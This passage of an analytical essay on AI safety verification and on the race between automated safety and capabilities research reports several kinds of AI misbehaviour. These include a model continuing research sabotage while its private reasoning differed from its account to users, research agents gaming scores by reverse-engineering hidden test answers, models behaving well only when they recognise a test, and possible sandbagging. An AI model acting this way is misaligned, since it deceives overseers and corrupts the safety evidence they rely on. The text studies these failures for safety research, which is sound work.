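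Both main alternatives to interpretability are becoming less dependable. Written reasoning is becoming less informative in some leading models, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Outward behaviour can also mislead. UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage research. In the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way, its private reasoning did not match the account it gave users 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two older models. Interpretability would therefore be more valuable now than when Amodei wrote his essay.

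### Checking proofs

Verification is furthest ahead in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it, along with a shorter version of 76,000 lines that appeared a few days later. Nobody has to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic to accept the result, which would be just as certain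 if a model known to deceive people had written the proof.

People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right claim. The Riemann hypothesis is that every point where a certain function equals zero, and whose real part lies between 0 and 1, has a real part of exactly one half. If somebody typed "some" instead of "every", Lean would certify a proof of a much easier theorem. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to read the proof. They have agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis means.

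### Checking programs

Engineers can prove things about software in the same way if they first write down exactly what it should do. One example is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else. In 2009, its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. The Firefox browser has used some cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs since 2017.

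Little software has a proof, mainly because proofs are expensive to write. AI could make them much cheaper, since a model that can help produce 17 million lines of checked mathematics can probably also write the long, tedious proofs that ordinary programs need. People would still have to get the specification right. For example, engineers might prove that a system never copies one user's password into another user's files. But if their specification doesn't cover timing, an attacker might still guess the password by measuring how long the system takes to respond.

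Verified software could make agents safer without anyone understanding how the agents work. Engineers could prove that the program between an agent and the internet blocks every address that isn't on an approved list, and the proof would hold regardless of the agent's goals. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a useful agent needs some access, and the proof doesn't cover what the agent will do with it.

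### Guaranteeing a model's behaviour

Researchers can prove some facts about neural networks if the networks are small and the facts can be stated precisely. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues studied networks for an aircraft collision-warning system, each with 300 hidden units. They proved, for instance, that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Every term in that claim is a number or a range of numbers, so a computer can check that there are no exceptions.

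Today's language models are hard to verify partly because they have billions of parameters, and partly because nobody has defined safe behaviour as exactly as mathematicians define a zero of a function. To state in Lean that an agent never harms anyone who isn't involved in its task, for example, an engineer would have to define harm, decide who counts as involved and specify how an action on a computer affects people in the world. The July attack depended on who counted as involved, because Mythos 5 kept treating the maintainer as part of the exercise.

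Engineers could replace a broad rule with a narrower one, such as "never submit code to a project that isn't on this list". A simple program can enforce that rule exactly, without any proof about the model. But an agent could obey it and still send a threatening email. Adding more rules covers more cases, but somebody has to think of each harm in advance. Anthropic had never tested the combination of circumstances that led to its worst incident.

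Without a proof, developers have to rely on samples. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases, which still allows for nearly 3,000 failures in a million. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for any model that recognises tests. UK AISI wrote in December 2026 that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

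### Checking agreements

A company's promise to slow down, or to test its agents before using them, is about what it does internally. Outsiders have begun to check such promises, but mostly with the company's permission and on its terms.

In late 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that evidence had been redacted. Although METR no longer had to take Anthropic's word, readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it in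 full might not have settled the matter.

Checking an AI system through the service a company sells is harder still. According to *Beyond Training*, an outside verifier would want to see whether a model reasons in a permitted way, whether its reasoning shows signs of deception, and how it gets from a request to an answer. OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google shows the full text in one of its online tools, but a program that connects to its models gets only a cryptographic signature. The signature can show that nobody has altered the reasoning between turns, but not what the reasoning contains.

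*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. They could find out, for example, what share of a company's internal agents its monitors cover. They could also examine how a model was trained, which outsiders can't reliably learn from the finished product. Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error made rewards depend partly on one model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of its training episodes. Such rewards give a model a reason to make its reasoning look good, and the public knows about the error only because Anthropic reported it.

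Even a company with complete access can miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August, it discovered that the scan had overlooked some records, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A treaty inspector would have to search somebody else's records just as thoroughly, possibly against the wishes of the people who keep them.

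Records alone can't verify some agreements. An AI-enforced treaty like the one MacAskill describes will have to wait for advances in interpretability, because a country can't yet confirm that even its own AIs would uphold the treaty. Simpler promises, such as publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor, are already easy to check.

Machine-checked proof came first, by several decades. Agents that can do long software tasks arrived before anyone could reliably inspect them. Autonomy is therefore ahead of interpretability for the danger that worries Amodei most, a capable agent that deceives its overseers.

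| Ability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking mathematical proofs | Arrived |
| Agents for long software tasks with tests they can't cheat | Arrived |
| Agents for other remote work | Partly arrived |
| Internal evidence that helps to diagnose a model | Partly arrived |
| Proving that a program meets its specification | Partly arrived, mainly for small and critical programs |
| Checking whether companies keep their promises | Partly arrived, mostly with the company's consent |
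| Reliable detection of most model problems from internals | Not arrived |
| Guarantees that a general-purpose agent will behave safely | Not arrived |
| Checking that another country's AIs are loyal to a treaty | Not arrived |

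## Whether AI will speed up safety research or capabilities research first

Agents could do long software tasks before anyone could reliably inspect them. The same agents might help safety researchers catch up, but they might equally help other researchers build stronger agents. Whether AI speeds up safety or capabilities research first may matter more than the order of any other milestones, because research produces all the others, and the field that AI speeds up first could get far ahead before AI speeds up the other.

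The AI safety researcher Jan Wehner imagines a world in which AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't do the same for safety research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make 20 years of progress at today's pace and safety research would make two. The 18-year gap wouldn't close when safety research sped up, because both fields would then be moving at the same speed. Wehner also imagines a world in which safety research speeds up first and people solve the key problems before they need the answers.

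Capabilities research can also speed itself up, since better models are better at research. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes this with the equation dC/dt = kC, where C is how good AI is at AI research and k is a constant, so C grows exponentially. If C doubled every six months, it would be 16 times as high after two years. The equation leaves out shortages of chips, data and new ideas, which might slow this growth.

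The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay that safety research has its own feedback loop, in which people can use capable AI to learn how to handle more capable AI. This would also lower Cotton-Barratt's safety tax. But if AI does the capabilities research while a shortage of human experts slows safety research, Carlsmith expects disaster unless making AI safe takes very little work.

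Automation has already begun. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But writing code is only part of research, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

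### Wehner's forecast

In early 2026, Wehner tried to predict which fields AI would speed up tenfold first. He rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier to automate. On a weighted average, safety scored 5.21 and capabilities 6.45.

The published ratings make it possible to work out how much each factor adds to capabilities' lead of 1.24 points.

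| Factor (a high score favours automation) | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Progress limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
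| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk that AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

Safety and capabilities research overlap in how easy they are to automate. Agent scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, is the easiest area to automate, with a score of 7.35, and alignment theory is the hardest, at 4.04. Interpretability scores 5.53, slightly higher than improving pretraining methods at 5.37, because testing new pretraining methods requires expensive training runs.

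Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns readers to take it lightly. He skimmed papers in each area, made his own ratings, and averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own ratings five-eighths of the weight. He also chose how much weight each factor got. The scores don't translate into time, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean a few months or many years.

If safety's average score for feedback rose to 7.5, the same as capabilities', its overall score would rise to 6.39 and the gap would almost disappear. Safety researchers would need tests of honesty or good oversight as clear as the tests capabilities researchers use for coding. This would be hard for alignment theory, which scores 1.4 for feedback. If the other four safety areas reached 7.5 and theory stayed where it was, safety's overall score would be 6.04.

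Computing power could also close the gap, but only if its weight rose from 2.5 to about 5.4. That would raise its share of the total from 29 to 47 per cent, making a shortage of chips almost as important as the other six factors combined. Someone who thinks AI companies already have far more ideas than chips to test them on might accept that weight. If chips were that scarce, a million automated researchers would do little for capabilities, because most of them would be waiting for chips, while safety researchers could still use the extra labour.

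A commenter thought the forecast had underrated a different problem for capabilities research. If an agent can work for a week, testing it properly also takes a week, so researchers will get slower feedback as their agents improve. Many safety experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. If this objection affects only the score for short tasks, capabilities research stays ahead of safety research, by 5.92 to 5.21, even when its score there is cut from 5.6 to 1.

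The commenter later decided that the problem belonged under feedback, where it could matter much more. But capabilities' feedback score would have to fall from 7.5 to about 3.2, slightly below safety's, for the two fields to tie. Some capabilities work would also avoid the problem. For example, engineers who make a model cheaper to run only need to show that it works as well as before.

### Carlsmith on judging research

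According to Carlsmith, if people can tell whether an AI has done a job well, they can train it on their verdicts, or at least keep adjusting it until it improves. If they can't, the AI may learn to flatter them or to cheat. He sorts research by how people judge it.

In "number-go-up" research, researchers check whether a measurement has improved, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a web page. Capabilities researchers have many such measurements. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory fits the data. These questions are less exact, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting the answers, so biologists and physicists have come to agree on a great deal. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think about an argument and discuss it, and they often disagree for centuries.

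Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is number-go-up research. Tracing the circuits inside a model is normal science. Deciding what would count as adequate evidence that a superintelligent system is safe is largely conceptual, because nobody can check the answer by trying the system out.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating experimental safety research, whose results he thinks are about as hard to judge as those in biology. Safety researchers can inspect and change a model as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and their experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities research.

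He would then use automated experimenters to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training, then ask physicists from other fields to recover those results with the model's help. This would show which methods of questioning the model worked. A method that passed many such tests would deserve more trust on questions whose answers nobody knows.

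The plan depends on the AI cooperating. A model secretly working against its developers could do bad research on purpose, or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful work from such a model, but finds the prospect "quite scary".

### Weak feedback in capabilities research

Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that poor feedback would slow capabilities research too. Models already cheat on the coding tasks that capabilities research depends on. A company that asked its AI for a plan to build AGI might get one that flattered its managers' own theories and then failed. Businesses also want AI to design products and cure diseases. The results are hard to judge quickly, so businesses have a strong reason to pay for better ways to evaluate them, which safety researchers could also use.

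Some evidence from 2026 supports him. Agents did badly at writing AI papers and at designing new tests for METR, although that work was capabilities research or close to it.

But Carlsmith lists reasons not to rely on this. Mistakes do less harm in capabilities research, where a failed training run wastes money and the team tries again, while a mistake in the argument that a dangerous model is safe may not allow a second attempt. The better methods could also come too late. If companies use their automated researchers on AI itself before biology, they might develop very powerful systems before solving the problem of judging scientific work in general.

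Lermen adds that a model can't fake a high score on a hard test of ability, but a model that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test is over. Measurements are therefore more reliable for an automated researcher working on coding than for one working on honesty, so the two fields differ in the quality of their feedback as well as the amount.

### Mathematics in 2026

If feedback is that important, AI should have advanced fastest in fields where people can check the answers, and in mathematics it did. In June, *AISN #74* (Hiscott, 2026) reported that an AI model had solved a well-known problem posed 80 years earlier. In November, the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six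 months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Mathematics has advantages besides feedback, though. Models can learn from centuries of written work, and mathematicians can test ideas without a laboratory or a training run. So the results fit the claim that feedback drives automation, but they can't separate its effect from the effects of these other advantages. A fairer test would measure how well AI does on a safety problem with a clear score.

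### Agents that do alignment research

Anthropic published such a test in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker, error-prone model as its teacher. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and training on correct answers would bring the strong model to 80 per cent, a score of 0.5 means the strong model reached 70 per cent.

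Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that shared their findings reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers fixed some of the weaknesses that allowed this, but the agents found more.

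The best method still worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's normal training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method badly.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, the agents could try to improve results on three to five tests, but they never saw one further test. Models trained with the agents' leading method did better than the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten faults. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as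 large.

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company can afford many failed attempts.

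Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them, but the choice of tests mattered. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't carry over to anything else. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating, such as building training data to imitate the test.

These studies suggest that the subject of safety research does not make it hard to automate. Agents made quick progress on deception when given a score to improve, just as they did in mathematics. But the deception scores are less trustworthy than Lean, which accepts only valid proofs. An agent that tries hard to pass a test for deception may produce a model that is honest only on that test. To close the gap in Wehner's forecast, safety researchers would therefore need scores that stay meaningful while thousands of agents try to raise them.

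### Work that nobody can score

Optimists think AI will soon match human alignment researchers. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay about work at Anthropic, describes a human-level automated alignment researcher as "in sight". Over 2025, Claude took over writing nearly all the research code and reading most of the transcripts. The essay argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher as good as they are could too.

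In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce safety research that looks finished but contains errors people miss, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Somebody still has to combine the agents' experiments into an estimate of whether the next model is safe, and people are bad at judging such estimates. Training agents to win human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

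The errors may also share a cause. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of three safety tests. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the model passes all three one time in a thousand. If the same agent designed all three around the same mistaken assumption, the model could pass all three 10 per cent of the time. A reviewer who assumed the tests were independent would then underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

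People couldn't read everything to find the mistake. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could get through about 100 million words, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the work. They could use other AIs to summarise it, but would need a way to know that the summaries were honest.

Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that running alignment experiments takes much the same skills as running capabilities experiments, so companies will automate both at about the same time and nobody needs to speed up the automation of alignment experiments. He would instead put effort into designing good measurements, which is closer to conceptual work. He warns that people might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment, in which case optimizing for the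 best available score could make a system worse.

On this evidence, the most likely order is that AI speeds up capabilities research first, the measurable part of safety research almost immediately after, and the work of judging whether a system is safe only later. Wehner's averages don't show this order because they combine measurable and conceptual safety work in one number. If the measurable work does speed up alongside capabilities research, its progress will depend heavily on how many agents and chips companies give it.

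### Reserving models and computing power

Wehner suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for its first month. Capabilities researchers would still have the old model, so the benefit depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose the old model makes research eight times as fast and the new one ten times. In that month, safety research would make ten months of progress at today's pace and capabilities research would make eight. Safety research would gain two months on capabilities research, which is useful but far too little to close an 18-year gap.

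No leading company is known to have adopted such a rule, and the nearest precedents serve other purposes. Project Glasswing's head start was for repairing software, and the online post *Proposal* recommends making that arrangement a standard release process. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside researchers to try new reasoning models and build better tests for them. Testing whether a model is dangerous is valuable, but it doesn't put the model to work on safety problems for a month.

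Outside researchers use public models, which may lag three to six months behind the best ones inside companies. They also have less money for agents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that gives safety researchers $1,000 in free credit, and sometimes more. At the $22 an hour that Wen's agents cost, $1,000 would pay for about 45 of the 800 hours that the experiment took.

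Reserving computing power for safety research could do more, because that research starts from a small base. If a company used 95 units of computing power for capabilities and 5 for safety, moving 5 units to safety would double the amount for safety and cut the amount for capabilities by only about 5 per cent.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, pledging at least 20 per cent of its computing power to safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed the pledge in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, had already said that the company was not keeping it.

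The same percentage reappeared in 2026 in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which reports that monitoring OpenAI's most capable models takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. If a company monitored half of its model use, and running models took half of its computing power, monitoring would add only 5 per cent to the total. That extra computing power would be used to guard today's agents, and none of it would have to go to research on making the next ones safe.

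Others would rather slow the automation of capabilities research directly. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it. Their statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that gave its best model to safety researchers for a month would face the same pressure from rivals that didn't.

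Outsiders may at least become able to check such promises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates computing power and how much of its research AI performs. The company also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it and monitor these figures. The evaluators could easily count chips, but they would also have to decide which experiments qualify as safety research. That can be hard because the same research can improve both safety and capabilities. Training from human feedback would have qualified as safety research in 2017, and five years later it helped to launch ChatGPT.
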